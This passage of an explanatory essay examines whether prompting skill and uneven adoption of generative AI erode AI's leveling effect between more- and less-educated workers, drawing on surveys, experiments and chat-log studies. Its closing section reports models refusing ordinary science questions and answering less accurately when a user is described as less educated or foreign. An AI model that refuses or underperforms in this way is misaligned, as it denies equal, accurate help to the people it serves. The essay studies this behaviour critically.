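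Unsuitable work cannot explain why so few clerks use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), *Mind the Gap*'s companion study of American workers, predicted AI use in each occupation from how many of its tasks a language model could speed up, then compared the prediction with actual use. The prediction for receptionists was 54 percent, but only 7.6 percent used AI. For customer service representatives, the prediction was 61 percent and actual use was 30 percent. Among chief executives, 80 percent used AI, against a prediction of 52 percent.

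Figures for single occupations are rough, since the analysis includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and its figure of 61 percent for construction equipment operators is hard to believe. But the shortfall appears across many clerical jobs, including bank tellers, medical secretaries and data entry staff. Bick and his co-authors suggest that standardised procedures, rules on confidential data, limited technical skills and weak incentives may contribute, though they do not test these explanations separately. Part of the shortfall may also come from the survey's definition of generative AI as software that responds to prompts. An agent whose software suggests replies without being asked might truthfully say they don't use it.

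Much of the remaining difference in who uses AI depends on employers. In the New York Fed survey, 37 percent of workers said their workplace offered no AI tools, and another 11 percent said their employer banned them. Only 15.9 percent said their employer offered AI training. In Denmark, almost half of workers say their employer provides AI tools, according to Connected Women in AI's *The uneven transition* (2026).

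In the seven-country survey, workers were much more likely to use AI if their employer encouraged it or supplied a tool. This held after Bick and his co-authors accounted for education, age, sex, industry, occupation and firm size. Training did not predict use once they also accounted for encouragement and tools. The link between employer support and use is a correlation, and it may partly reflect employers buying tools for staff who already used them. Even so, if a bank blocks ChatGPT, its tellers are held back by lack of access rather than by poor prompting.

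Lack of interest is a poor explanation for why less-educated workers use AI less. The New York Fed asked workers without access to AI training how much pay they would give up for an otherwise identical job that offered the training. Workers without a college degree would give up significantly more than graduates, though about 61 percent of all respondents would give up nothing.

Prompting skill matters more directly where workers have a tool but are unsure how to use it. Someone whose first few requests produce useless answers may reasonably conclude that the tool is useless. Weak prompting then lowers both the number of uses and the gain per use in the formula for the gap. Imas and Shukla describe a study of 595 Norwegian business students in which women were less likely than men to persist when the tool failed at the first attempt. GRIP's *ChatGPT use depends on employer restrictions and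 training, study finds* reports that Danish women were as optimistic as men about ChatGPT's potential to raise productivity, but more often said they needed training before they could use it, while men more often named employer restrictions and confidentiality.

People who start using AI also tend to find more uses for it. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, workers who had used it for at least six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, out of an average of 4.7. Early users may just be keener, so the study also predicted each worker's use of AI on most of their tasks from how other people handled those tasks, which the worker's own enthusiasm cannot affect. When the share of a worker's other tasks done with AI rose by 10 percentage points, the chance of using it on the remaining task rose by 5 to 7 points. The estimate assumes that enthusiasts don't end up with more AI-friendly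 tasks than colleagues in the same broad occupation. If the estimate is right, workers who start late miss practice that would have shown them what else to ask for.

But skilled, educated people with a licence also leave these tools unused. Imas and Shukla cite a study of 100,000 engineers at 500 firms, in which only about half had begun using an AI coding tool 18 months after their firm bought it. They also describe a Microsoft department where use of the company's Copilot assistant jumped at launch and then collapsed because employees had no protected time to learn it. Habit, doubts about a tool and lack of time can keep people from using it even when they could write a good prompt.

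Fear of being judged has the least evidence behind it. In the Norwegian study, women were more likely to see using AI as cheating, and the gap in use between men and women disappeared once the researchers accounted for these differences in perception. But the study looked at students rather than workers, and compared men with women rather than people with different levels of education or pay. A clerk who worries that her manager will think less of her for using ChatGPT may well avoid it too, but her reluctance would have nothing to do with how well she prompts.

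These causes explain the average differences between groups much better than they explain individuals. In the American data, a worker's occupation accounts for less than 20 percent of the variation in who uses AI. When Bick and his co-authors looked at whether a person used AI for a particular task, the task explained 11 percent of the variation. Adding education, age, sex and race raised this to only 13 percent, but adding a separate term for each worker raised it to 44 percent. Some people use AI for nearly everything and others for nothing, even when they have similar jobs and schooling.

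### How much less use it takes to widen the gap

The Argentine experiment by Lombardi and her co-authors makes it possible to estimate how much a difference in use matters. Without AI, the more-educated participants scored 0.548 standard deviations (SD) higher than the less-educated. A standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. Access to the assistant raised the scores of the more educated by 0.834 SD and those of the less educated by 1.242 SD. If *m* and *l* are the shares of the two groups that use AI, and non-users gain nothing, the average gap becomes:

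*gap with AI = 0.548 + 0.834m − 1.242l*

The gap stays the same when 1.242*l* equals 0.834*m*, which happens when the less educated use AI about 67 percent as often as the more educated. If they use it less than that, the gap widens, even though each less educated user gains more from it.

| Scenario | More educated who use AI | Less educated who use AI | Gap with AI (SD) | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
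| Everyone uses it | 100% | 100% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Close to break-even | 60% | 40% | 0.55 | 1.01 |
| Half as many of the less educated | 60% | 30% | 0.68 | 1.23 |
| Rates from the New York Fed survey | 58.7% | 22.9% | 0.75 | 1.37 |

If 60 percent of more-educated people and 30 percent of less-educated people use the assistant, the average gap between the groups grows from 0.548 to about 0.68 SD. A less-educated user would score about 0.69 SD above a more-educated non-user, while a more-educated user would score almost 1.4 SD above a less-educated non-user. The average gap widens because the second pairing is much more common.

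If both groups used AI equally often, weak prompting would widen the gap only if it cut the less educated group's gain by more than a third, from 1.242 SD to below 0.834 SD. If the less educated use AI only half as often, their gain per user would have to rise to 1.67 SD, a third more than they gained in the experiment, to keep the gap where it was. Prompting lessons that didn't also persuade more people to use AI would have to be very effective to make up for lower use.

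The calculation relies on several assumptions, which don't all bias it in the same direction. Lombardi and her co-authors measured the effect of having access to the assistant, but the calculation treats this as the effect of using it. If less-educated participants ignored the assistant more often than others did, the less-educated participants who used it gained more than the calculation assumes, and the break-even rate would be below 67 percent. The calculation also assumes that people who choose to use AI at work would gain as much as the average participant in the experiment. If the less-educated workers who take it up are those who would benefit most, the gap would widen less.

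The choice of task matters most, because the gains were measured on a single email task while the use rates cover the whole economy. Many less-educated workers don't use AI because their jobs involve little writing, so not using it doesn't change how they compare with others at a task they never do. Among people who do the same job, as Ruth and Dan do, use rates are probably closer together than 60 and 30 percent. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, which covers the whole range of jobs, slower adoption by lower-skilled workers reduces the leveling but doesn't reverse it.

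A better estimate needs use and gains measured for the same workers. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* (Bloom and Moore, 2026) is a registered trial that could provide one. A large technology company randomly gave some of its sales and support staff a set of AI tools, including software that listens to calls and suggests what to say, and withheld them from the rest for several quarters. The researchers plan to measure how many employees took up the tools and how the effects differed by skill and time in the job. The trial is due to end on 31 December 2026.

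## How much differences in asking cost

Two people who use a chatbot can get very different amounts of help from it. The Argentine experiment that Lombardi described is the most direct test of how much this disadvantages people with less schooling, because both education groups did the same task with the same assistant and the researchers kept every message. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), which Lombardi co-authored, gives the full account.

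### A business problem and a preloaded report

In late 2025, the researchers recruited 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 through three survey companies. They classed 520 of them as less educated, meaning they had finished high school but had completed less than half of a postsecondary degree, if any. The other 654 had completed more than half of a degree, and most had finished it. Moving the cut-off did not change the results.

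Each participant played an employee whose boss had emailed about a problem. In one version, the business sells burgers through a delivery platform, and customers of its North branch complain that orders arrive late. The boss wants to know whether the platform is at fault, whether North has had more orders than the South branch, whether anything else in an attached report matters, and what to do. According to the report, couriers take about the same time at both branches, but North's kitchen needs 29 minutes per order and South's needs 18. North's two grill cooks had worked there for two weeks on average, and South's for four months. A good reply had to use these facts to explain the delays and suggest a remedy. The best third of each group earned gift cards worth about fifteen hours' pay at the minimum wage.

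Cruces and colleagues gave 562 randomly chosen participants a chat window with an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers had already loaded the report into it, including the chart and the table, but not the boss's email, so the assistant didn't have the boss's request if a participant typed only "solve the task". Before starting, this group did a short tutorial in which they typed "solve the task" about a map, saw it fail, and then asked the full question. The tutorial also suggested pasting in the whole instructions and told people they could copy the assistant's answers. About three quarters of each education group finished the tutorial.

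This set-up made asking much easier than it is in most jobs. Nobody had to find the right documents, and the boss's email was already close to a complete prompt. Participants still had to realize that they should give the assistant the email's questions, but the tutorial had just taught them to do that.

| Outcome | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without AI (SD) | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
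| Score with AI (SD) | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Found the root cause without AI | 49.5% | 64.7% | 15.2 points |
| Found the root cause with AI | 84.1% | 88.1% | 4.0 points |
| Minutes taken without AI | 10.7 | 10.4 | 0.3 |
| Minutes taken with AI | 9.7 | 8.9 | 0.8 |

The gap in scores fell from 0.548 to 0.139 SD, but the gap in speed did not shrink. More-educated participants saved slightly more time, although the difference could be due to chance, so the gap in quality per minute would shrink a little less than the gap in scores.

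A language model marked every reply ten times against a detailed rubric. Two economics students also marked 117 of the replies without knowing who had used AI, and their average marks correlated at 0.95 with the model's. The maximum score could have hidden some of the more educated participants' advantage, since 21 percent of those with access to the assistant scored at or near full marks, compared with 13 percent of the less educated. But the gap narrowed by a similar amount when an outside researcher had a model rank the replies against each other, a method with no maximum score.

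The remaining gap of 0.139 SD may be due to chance. Its p-value is 0.110, so if AI had closed the gap completely, a difference at least this large would still appear in about 11 percent of such experiments. The standard error of 0.087 gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.31 SD. The data are therefore consistent with no remaining gap, but also with one more than half its original size.

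### What the two groups typed

Of the 562 people with access, 471 used the assistant. Cruces and colleagues had a language model classify the conversations. The two education groups put in about the same effort, sending roughly three messages and 800 characters each. Both groups also asked for help with about 61 percent of the task, with each of the boss's questions weighted by its marks.

More-educated participants wrote somewhat better prompts. One index combined whether participants gave the assistant context, such as the boss's email, with whether they asked it to reason carefully, such as by justifying its claims from the data or cross-checking sources. More-educated participants scored 0.174 SD higher on this index, a small difference. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen more-educated participant would outscore a randomly chosen less-educated one only about 55 percent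 of the time. More-educated participants were also more likely to open with a specific message (36 versus 29 percent) and to develop the task over several substantial messages (22 versus 14 percent).

Less-educated users were more likely to hand in the assistant's text unchanged, at 70 percent against 60 percent. Cruces and colleagues suggest that more-educated users did better partly because they combined the assistant's text with their own writing, but their regressions don't support this. Users who copied everything scored about 0.1 SD higher than users who copied only part. That difference is probably noise, but it gives no sign that copying everything lowered scores. The assistant had access to the right report, and its text was usually good enough to send for this task.

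The best predictor of a high score was how much of the task a person asked about. People who asked for help with every part scored about 1.5 SD higher than people who asked for help with none, and this measure accounts for 42 percent of the variation in scores among users. Many participants evidently left parts out, since the burger email is about 1,000 characters long in English translation, more than the average participant sent in the whole conversation. Pasting in the email would have covered every question, but people with more schooling were hardly more thorough. They asked about 61.5 percent of the task, compared with 60.8 percent for people with less schooling.

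If that association is causal, asking about the whole task instead of 61 percent of it would have raised the average user's score by almost 0.6 SD. Poor asking therefore lowered scores substantially, but by about the same amount in both groups, so it had little effect on the gap between them.

### Estimating the erosion

The average scores give the largest plausible figure for erosion if the whole remaining gap exists because the less educated used the assistant worse. In that case, they could have gained 1.242 + 0.139 = 1.381 SD with equally good use, so they lost 0.139 SD, or about a tenth of the possible gain.

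Taking the confidence interval for the gap instead of the single best estimate, the loss could be anything from nothing to about a fifth.

A tenth is probably too high for the effect of prompting alone, because the more educated also brought more knowledge to the task. They may have understood the report better or spotted a weak answer sooner. The chat logs can be used to estimate roughly how much of the gap the prompts could explain. For each measure, the difference between the groups is multiplied by the difference in scores per unit of that measure. The result is the part of the gap that the measure would explain if the link were causal.

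| What users did | More educated minus less educated | Score difference that goes with it (SD) | Gap it would explain (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave detailed instructions for working through the task | 0.174 SD | 0.250 per SD | 0.044 |
| Gave detailed instructions for drafting | 0.066 SD | 0.173 per SD | 0.011 |
| Opened with a highly specific message | 6.7 points | 0.577 | 0.039 |
| Spread the work over several substantial messages | 7.5 points | 0.311 | 0.023 |
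| Refined the answer over several rounds | 0.8 points | 0.289 | 0.002 |
| Asked about a larger share of the task | 0.7 points | 1.495 | 0.010 |
| Copied less of the assistant's text | 10.1 points fewer copied everything | Small and negative | −0.042 |

The rows about prompting add up to about 0.13 SD, nearly the whole remaining gap, but that total counts some behaviour more than once. Someone who pasted the boss's email into the first message would score higher on the index of detailed instructions, the specificity of the opening and the share of the task covered. Cruces and colleagues ran separate regressions for these groups of measures, so the coefficients don't adjust for the overlap. The largest row is 0.044 SD, about 3 percent of what the less educated could have gained.

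These are correlations between what people chose to type and how well they did. A person who writes a careful prompt probably also reads the report carefully, which would make the prompt look more useful than it was. The language model that classified the conversations must also have made some mistakes, and random mistakes usually make correlations look weaker.

Part of the remaining gap may also come from people who never used the assistant. Among those with access, 81 percent of the less educated and 86 percent of the more educated used it. The researchers estimate that 11 percent of less-educated people without access used AI anyway, so access raised the share using AI by 70 points. Dividing the 1.242 SD gain by 0.70 gives about 1.8 SD for each person who used AI because they had access. If the less educated had used the assistant as often as the more educated, their average would have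 been about 0.09 SD higher, assuming non-users would have gained as much as users. That would leave about 0.05 SD, or less than 4 percent of the possible gain, for worse prompts and all other differences.

In this experiment, less educated participants lost between almost nothing and a tenth of their possible gain because of weaker prompting, and the loss was more likely in the lower half of that range. It could easily be larger in workplaces, because Cruces and colleagues found the documents for their participants, spelled out what the boss wanted and gave them a lesson in prompting.

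The participants were also people who could use a computer. Panellists from the survey companies had to use a computer rather than a phone, and 35 percent of those who qualified for the experiment did not finish it. People who struggle with typing or long documents were probably less likely to take part, and they may also struggle most with prompts.

### Answering without the assistant

Right after sending their reply, all participants wrote a short explanation of the cause and answered two multiple-choice questions about the report, both without AI. In the scenario, the boss has been ill, hasn't read the email and wants the explanation before a meeting.

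Less-educated people who had access to the assistant scored 0.171 SD higher on these questions than those who had worked without it. More-educated people scored 0.071 SD higher with access, a difference that could be due to chance. The education gap was 0.300 SD among people who had worked without AI and 0.200 SD among those with access, but this narrowing could also be due to chance. The assistant made people's replies much more alike, but it did not clearly reduce the education gap in what they could explain afterwards.

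Cruces and colleagues split the people with access to AI by whether they asked for help with more of the task than the median participant and whether they spent longer on it. Those who asked for more help wrote about equally good replies whether they worked quickly or slowly (1.97 and 1.88 SD). But the slow workers learned more, scoring 0.73 SD on the questions without AI, compared with 0.07 SD for the quick ones.

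The comparison shows how a person can ask well and still understand little of what they send. Dan could forward the customer's questions, paste the reply and send an excellent letter that he couldn't explain on the phone an hour later. But participants chose how long to spend, and conscientious people probably do better on follow-up questions whatever tool they use. The follow-up questions were also about the same business problem, so they don't show whether anyone got better at solving new ones.

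### A competence that grades did not predict

Schooling may not be the best predictor of who uses AI badly. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) argue that grades and prior knowledge matter little once people have a chatbot, and that a separate skill, which they call AI interaction competence, decides who gains. This skill is broader than prompting because it includes filtering and checking the answers and refining them over several rounds, as well as writing clear prompts.

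Anand and Idan studied 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineering undergraduates. Everyone first took a 15-question test, and those with fewer than eight correct answers counted as novices. The students then spent at least three hours a day for three days teaching themselves how large language models work. One group, chosen at random, could use only the free version of ChatGPT. The other could use textbooks, videos, websites and classmates, but no language model. All of them then took a 28-question exam, with a page of notes allowed, and the top tenth earned a $150 bonus.

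Students who studied with ChatGPT earned 56 percent of the available marks on average, against 48 percent for the others. The benefit did not differ detectably with students' grades (p = 0.59) or their score on the first test (p = 0.2), but it grew with AI interaction competence (p < 0.05). In a further analysis that combined competence with prior knowledge, novices benefited more than advanced students, but only if they were highly competent with AI. Novices with low competence gained much less.

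If this result holds, Dan's future depends less on his schooling or experience than on whether he is good with chatbots. But the study has several weaknesses, and the most serious is how it measures competence with chatbots. Anand and Idan say that students rated their own competence in a survey before the experiment. In their results, though, they write that students did not rate it and that the researchers inferred it from behaviour, without describing the behaviour or the scoring. They can't have inferred it from how students used ChatGPT during the three days, because the analysis needs a score for both groups and the comparison group was not allowed to use ChatGPT. If students did rate themselves, the measure may reflect confidence or enthusiasm as much as skill.

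This problem is worse because the exam was about language models. Students who are good at using these models probably use them a lot and are curious about them. They may have got more out of ChatGPT because they already knew what to ask about this particular topic. They might not have a similar advantage if the subject were tax law.

Twenty students left the group without ChatGPT before the final exam, compared with nine from the group with it, and Anand and Idan analysed only those who stayed. The study understates the chatbot's benefit if the least motivated students left the group without ChatGPT, since those remaining would be stronger than average, and overstates it if the busiest and most able left. Dropout could also distort the link with competence, because students who were keen on AI may have been especially annoyed at having to study without it.

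Anand and Idan also give few effect sizes. They report that the benefit grew significantly with competence, but not by how many marks, so we can't calculate the erosion. They found no significant link with grades or prior knowledge, but there may still have been one, because only a large difference would stand out in a sample this small. Their exploratory analysis suggests that students who knew least at the start gained nothing obvious from ChatGPT compared with ordinary study, which fits poorly with the claim that prior knowledge did not matter.

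Anand and Idan randomly divided the novices who used ChatGPT into four groups. One got no extra help, another had to study for four hours a day instead of three, and a third could work with classmates. The fourth received a conceptual map, which listed the essential topics in a recommended order. With this map, a novice could see what to ask about next, which is hard to know in an unfamiliar subject.

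Novices with the map scored 45 percent on average, compared with 38 percent for unaided novices. Scores also varied less with the map, with a standard deviation of 14 points instead of 22. The extra hour of study made no difference. The map seemed to help students with low AI interaction competence most, as one would expect if it made up for asking poorly.

Seven points is a sizeable loss for people who lacked only a list of topics. But both the difference in averages and the extra benefit for less competent students were only weakly significant, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.10. Anand and Idan also gave no maps to students who worked without ChatGPT. A syllabus also helps people who study from textbooks, so the map may simply have been good teaching. To show that it repaired poor prompting, the study would need a fourth comparison, between novices with and without a map, none of whom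 had a chatbot.

### Apprentices with the same training

*Task Expansion with Generative AI*, a larger experiment by Brosch, Langer and colleagues, gave 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools work tasks instead of an exam. Some were randomly assigned ChatGPT accounts, and the others worked without the internet, as apprentices do in their official examinations. Each apprentice solved three tasks from their occupation. One was within the curriculum, and two deliberately went beyond it into work that early-career software or network engineers do.

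Access to ChatGPT raised scores by 26 to 44 percentage points, depending on the task, which roughly doubled performance. The gain was largest on the task that apprentices had trained for, and 26 to 31 points on the two tasks beyond the curriculum, so AI did not simply help most where people knew least. Part of the improvement came from apprentices attempting tasks they would otherwise have left blank. On comprehension questions answered afterwards without AI, apprentices who had used ChatGPT did no worse than the others, and on several tasks they did better. The comparison group had no internet access, so a search engine might have provided some of the gain.

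Apprentices with above-median self-reported AI literacy generally gained more. The difference came mainly from survey items about being able to use AI effectively, and much less from items about how the technology works. Gains did not vary systematically with apprentices' schooling before their training. The researchers planned both comparisons in advance, which reduces the risk of a chance result from comparing many subgroups. The trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *New Technologies and Productivity* (2025), lists AI literacy, educational attainment and ability as the main ways of splitting the results.

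Like Anand and Idan, Brosch and colleagues found that skill with AI predicted gains and earlier education did not. Their evidence is stronger because the sample is almost four times as large and the tasks resemble paid work. But they compared apprentices by how they rated their own AI skill, and those who rated themselves highly may also be more interested in computers or more confident programmers, which could explain why they got more out of ChatGPT.

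The lack of a link with schooling could have several explanations. AI literacy might be spread evenly across apprentices with different schooling. Or the less-schooled may have had more to gain from AI but used it less well, so that the two effects cancelled out. In that case, weaker use of AI would have eroded their gains even though the results looked equal. The apprentices had also all spent years in the same trade with a standardised curriculum, so their earlier schooling may no longer have made much difference to how they worked.

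### When prompting skill widens a gap

People who are better at prompting gain more from AI, but this affects the gap between Ruth and Dan only if Ruth is the better prompter. If prompting skill is unrelated to job skill, some veterans will gain more than other veterans, and some newcomers more than other newcomers, but poor prompts will reduce the average gain equally in both groups.

A simple formula makes the condition precise. Measure job skill by output without AI, and express both job skill and prompting skill in standard deviations from the average. Suppose each worker's gain from AI is:

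*gain = a − b × job skill + c × prompting skill*

Here *a* is the average gain. The number *b* is how much less a worker gains for each standard deviation of job skill, because the tool offers things the worker already knew. The number *c* is how much each standard deviation of prompting skill adds. If the two skills have a correlation of *r*, a worker who is one standard deviation better at the job is on average *r* standard deviations better at prompting. The gap between workers of different job skill then becomes:

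*remaining gap = 1 − b + c × r*

The term *c × r* is the part of the gap that prompting adds. It is zero if prompting skill doesn't affect results or is unrelated to job skill. The table uses invented numbers, with *b* fixed at 0.6, so AI would leave a gap of 0.40 if the two skills were unrelated.

| Correlation between job skill and prompting skill | Remaining gap if prompting matters a little (*c* = 0.3) | Remaining gap if prompting matters a lot (*c* = 0.9) |
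|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.30 |

If job skill and prompting skill are positively correlated, differences in prompting skill always erode some of the leveling, but they reverse it only if *c × r* exceeds *b*. Since *r* cannot exceed 1, for that to happen an extra standard deviation of prompting skill has to be worth more than the advantage that AI takes away from an extra standard deviation of job skill. If the correlation is negative, so that weaker workers are better at prompting, prompting skill narrows the gap further.

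The formula also shows how AI can increase inequality without widening the gap between skilled and unskilled workers. If prompting skill matters a great deal but is unrelated to job skill, the average newcomer catches up with the average veteran while individual scores spread out. Something like this may have happened in Anand and Idan's exam, where the standard deviation of scores was 26 points with ChatGPT and 23 without it.

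So the size of the correlation matters as much as the value of a good prompt, and only one group of researchers has carefully estimated anything close to it. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants first worked alone and then with one of two language models. Their statistical model adjusts for question difficulty and estimates two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI.

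A model that gave people separate abilities for working alone and working with AI predicted their answers clearly better than a model with only one ability. The highest correlation between the two abilities was 0.64, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.79, among the people whose solo ability was measured most precisely. Even at the top of that interval, how well people work alone would leave 38 percent of the variation in their ability to work with AI unexplained. The people who were best alone were likely, but not certain, to stay near the top with AI. People whose prompts showed a better sense of what the AI knew also did better with it, though they were no better at solving problems alone.

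The correlation of 0.64 probably overstates the link between job skill and prompting skill. Someone who knows physics answers more physics questions correctly with or without AI, so that knowledge counts towards both abilities. Even though the two abilities were correlated, AI narrowed the gap between the strongest and weakest solvers by about 59 percent, leaving about 0.4 of it. In the formula's terms, any advantage the strong solvers had in working with AI was much smaller than the help AI gave the weak ones. But the questions were short and completely worded, with a fixed set of answers, which left people little to explain to the model.

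The link looks closer when people are learning or working in a technical subject. In *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025), a study of data science students, technical experience was the strongest predictor of success on homework done with AI. Experienced students gave the model clearer context, broke problems into parts and used the model strategically, while novices tended to turn to it when they got stuck. Someone who can already break down a programming problem can do most of what writing a good prompt about it requires.

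Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, ran a randomised experiment with 318 university students who learned either Python programming or game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. Two thirds of them could use a GPT model while studying, and everyone took the exam without it. The researchers used the logs to separate students who worked actively, by trying problems themselves first, checking answers or correcting mistakes, from those who ignored the assistant or copied from it. Students with more prior knowledge were more likely to work actively in both courses, as were students from higher-ranked universities in game theory.

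Active students also did better on the exam. Once Yi and colleagues accounted for how students had used the assistant, the advantage of a better background shrank by 14 to 19 percent in game theory and by about 31 percent in Python. This is what one would expect if better prompting and checking help people keep part of an existing advantage when they work with AI. But the study didn't assign students to be active or passive, and those who tried problems themselves would probably have done better with a textbook too. The exam also measured what students had learned, whereas an employer who gives Dan a chatbot mostly cares about the letters he writes with it.

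Education, job performance and experience probably don't all have the same correlation with prompting skill. In the Argentine chat logs, prompt quality differed by less than a fifth of a standard deviation between the two education groups, which suggests a weak link. For performance, Riedl and Weidmann's estimate is the best available, and it points to a moderate link at most. Newcomers may even prompt better than experienced workers, because younger and less experienced workers tend to use AI more and so get more practice. Ruth may know exactly what a good complaint letter contains and still not think to tell the chatbot, while Dan, who has used one since school, routinely pastes in the whole file. No experiment has yet measured the prompting skill of new and experienced workers in the same job and then compared how much each group gained from AI.

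## How the model's answer changes with the person asking

Suppose Ruth and Dan both ask the chatbot about a customer whose kitchen has flooded. Ruth pastes in the policy and asks whether the exclusion for gradual leaks applies. Dan types "customer angry about leak, do we pay". Ruth gets a reasoned paragraph about the exclusion, and Dan gets general remarks about home insurance.

The model may match the complexity of the writing it receives. It may lack the facts, because Dan never told it what the policy covers. Or it may give Dan a worse answer because his wording, or a profile the software has stored, suggests he has little schooling. Dan can ask for more detail and paste in the policy, but he can do little about a model that gives worse answers to people who seem uneducated. He would probably never find out, since he doesn't see Ruth's answers.

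These explanations are hard to separate in chat logs, because people who write differently usually also ask about different things. Experiments can separate them by sending a model the same question many times and changing one feature of the request, but the most striking numbers come from logs.

### Prompts and answers at the same school level

Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, randomly sampled one million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by their employer, Anthropic. The conversations took place between 13 and 20 November 2025, and most used the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's summary.

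The researchers had Claude estimate, for each conversation, how many years of education a person would need to understand the user's prompts and how many to understand the replies. They did not ask users about their schooling. Both estimates averaged 12.2 years, roughly the end of high school. The researchers then averaged each estimate by country and by US state, using internet addresses to locate users.

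In countries and US states where users wrote more sophisticated prompts, they also received more sophisticated answers. The correlation between average prompt and answer sophistication was 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across US states (1 would be a perfect correlation). Appel and colleagues write that this "highlights the importance of skills" and suggests that the way people prompt determines how effective the AI can be. They also infer that better-educated countries may be better placed to benefit from AI, regardless of how many people there use it. If they are right, Dan's plain writing puts him at a disadvantage before he has had a chance to judge the answer.

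This interpretation depends on more sophisticated answers being more useful. But Dan's customers need letters they can follow, so a reply at the level of a newspaper would be better than one that takes a law degree to understand. Harder questions also need more sophisticated answers, whoever asks them. In Anthropic's data, requests for help with software scored 13.8 years for both prompts and answers, while requests about managing everyday life scored 9.1 for prompts and 9.4 for answers.

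Differences in topic alone can therefore make the two averages move together. If 60 percent of a country's conversations were about software and 40 percent about everyday life, its prompts would average 11.9 years and its answers 12.0. In a country with 30 percent software and 70 percent everyday life, the averages would be 10.5 and 10.7, even though people in both countries write about each topic in exactly the same way.

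Claude also rated both the prompt and the answer in each conversation. If it tends to overrate text about tax, for instance, the error raises both scores and strengthens the correlation between them. Anthropic compared its new measures with a human researcher's ratings on a small set of conversations and aimed only for "directional accuracy", meaning that more complex text should get a higher number. One outside check supports the prompt scores, since prompts about an occupation's work score higher when more of its workers have degrees, but it doesn't show that Claude rated the answers independently.

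Appel and colleagues find that Claude succeeds less often in countries where prompts are more sophisticated, and they suggest that educated populations may attempt harder tasks. Across US states, success rises with the sophistication of prompts, but the link is no longer significant after they account for other differences, such as the mix of uses. Success here is Claude's own estimate of whether it completed the task, so neither pattern is strong evidence about how good the help was.

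Claude's estimates in the report imply that people finish tasks about 9 times faster with its help when the prompts need 12 years of schooling, and 12 times faster when they need 16. Claude completed 70 percent of tasks below high school level and 66 percent of college-level tasks. Multiplying speed by success rate gives about 7.9 for the college tasks and 6.3 for the high school tasks, even using the 70 percent rate, which is slightly high for them. The estimated gain is therefore still larger for the more complex tasks.

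These figures describe tasks rather than people. A surgeon's request for a packing list ranks low on the scale, and a school leaver's request about a pasted legal contract ranks high. If the estimates are right, Claude saves more time on complex work. Someone like Ruth, who handles the more complex cases, would then gain more even if Dan prompted just as well. That would reverse the pattern of less-skilled workers gaining more, but a gap in prompting skill would not be the cause.

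### How averaging raises a correlation

The correlation between country averages can be close to 1 even when individual prompts and their answers are barely related. Suppose the average level varies across countries with a standard deviation of 1 year, shifting prompts and answers equally. Within each country, individual prompts and answers vary independently around their averages, each with a standard deviation of 3 years. A sophisticated prompt is then no more likely than a plain one from the same country to get a sophisticated answer.

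For averages of *n* conversations per country, the correlation is:

*correlation = 1² / (1² + 3²/n)*

Averaging doesn't reduce the 1² on both lines, which is the variation that prompts and answers share. It divides the individual variation, 3², by the number of conversations.

| Conversations averaged per country | Correlation between prompts and answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.85 |
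| 200 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |

The charts in Anthropic's report include only countries with at least 200 conversations. In one hypothetical world where Claude does nothing to match individual users, the country averages would still correlate at about 0.96.

In reality, individual prompts and answers must correlate more strongly than 0.10, if only because a question and its answer share a topic. But the 0.925 figure can't show how strongly they correlate, or whether two people who ask the same thing in different words get different help. Anthropic could learn more from its own data by comparing individual conversations about the same task in the same country.

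### When the prompt describes the user

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether models give worse answers to people who seem less educated by keeping the questions the same and changing only the description of the user. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small version of Llama 3 on 1,000 multiple-choice science questions and 817 questions designed to catch models repeating popular misconceptions. Before each question, they placed either a short autobiography of the user or nothing.

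One of these autobiographies belonged to "Alexei", who came from a small Russian village, had little schooling, and liked fishing and old cars. One science question asked which type of bomb releases an especially large share of its energy as heat. Without an autobiography, Claude correctly answered nuclear bombs. With Alexei's, it declined to discuss explosives and offered to talk about fishing or folk music instead. Claude refused 10.9 percent of questions from less-educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent when there was no autobiography.

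Alexei also wrote in broken English, so Claude may have been reacting to his language as well as his schooling. The researchers therefore ran another test using pairs of autobiographies with very similar wording and the same hobbies, varying only the person's education and country. The table shows the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | No description | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
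|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude lost 4 points for the less-educated American and 26 for the less-educated Iranian. GPT-4's score hardly changed, though it fell two to three points in another test where the researchers matched the descriptions less closely. Llama 3 did much worse with all four descriptions, and its second-worst score came with the well-educated American, so the stated education can't explain its losses. The mere presence of a description can't explain them either, because Llama 3 lost nothing on the same questions when the researchers used descriptions adapted from real PhD students' own.

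Few people introduce themselves the way Alexei does before asking a science question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their user descriptions, which a language model wrote, were caricatures and may exaggerate the effect. All three models are also long out of date.

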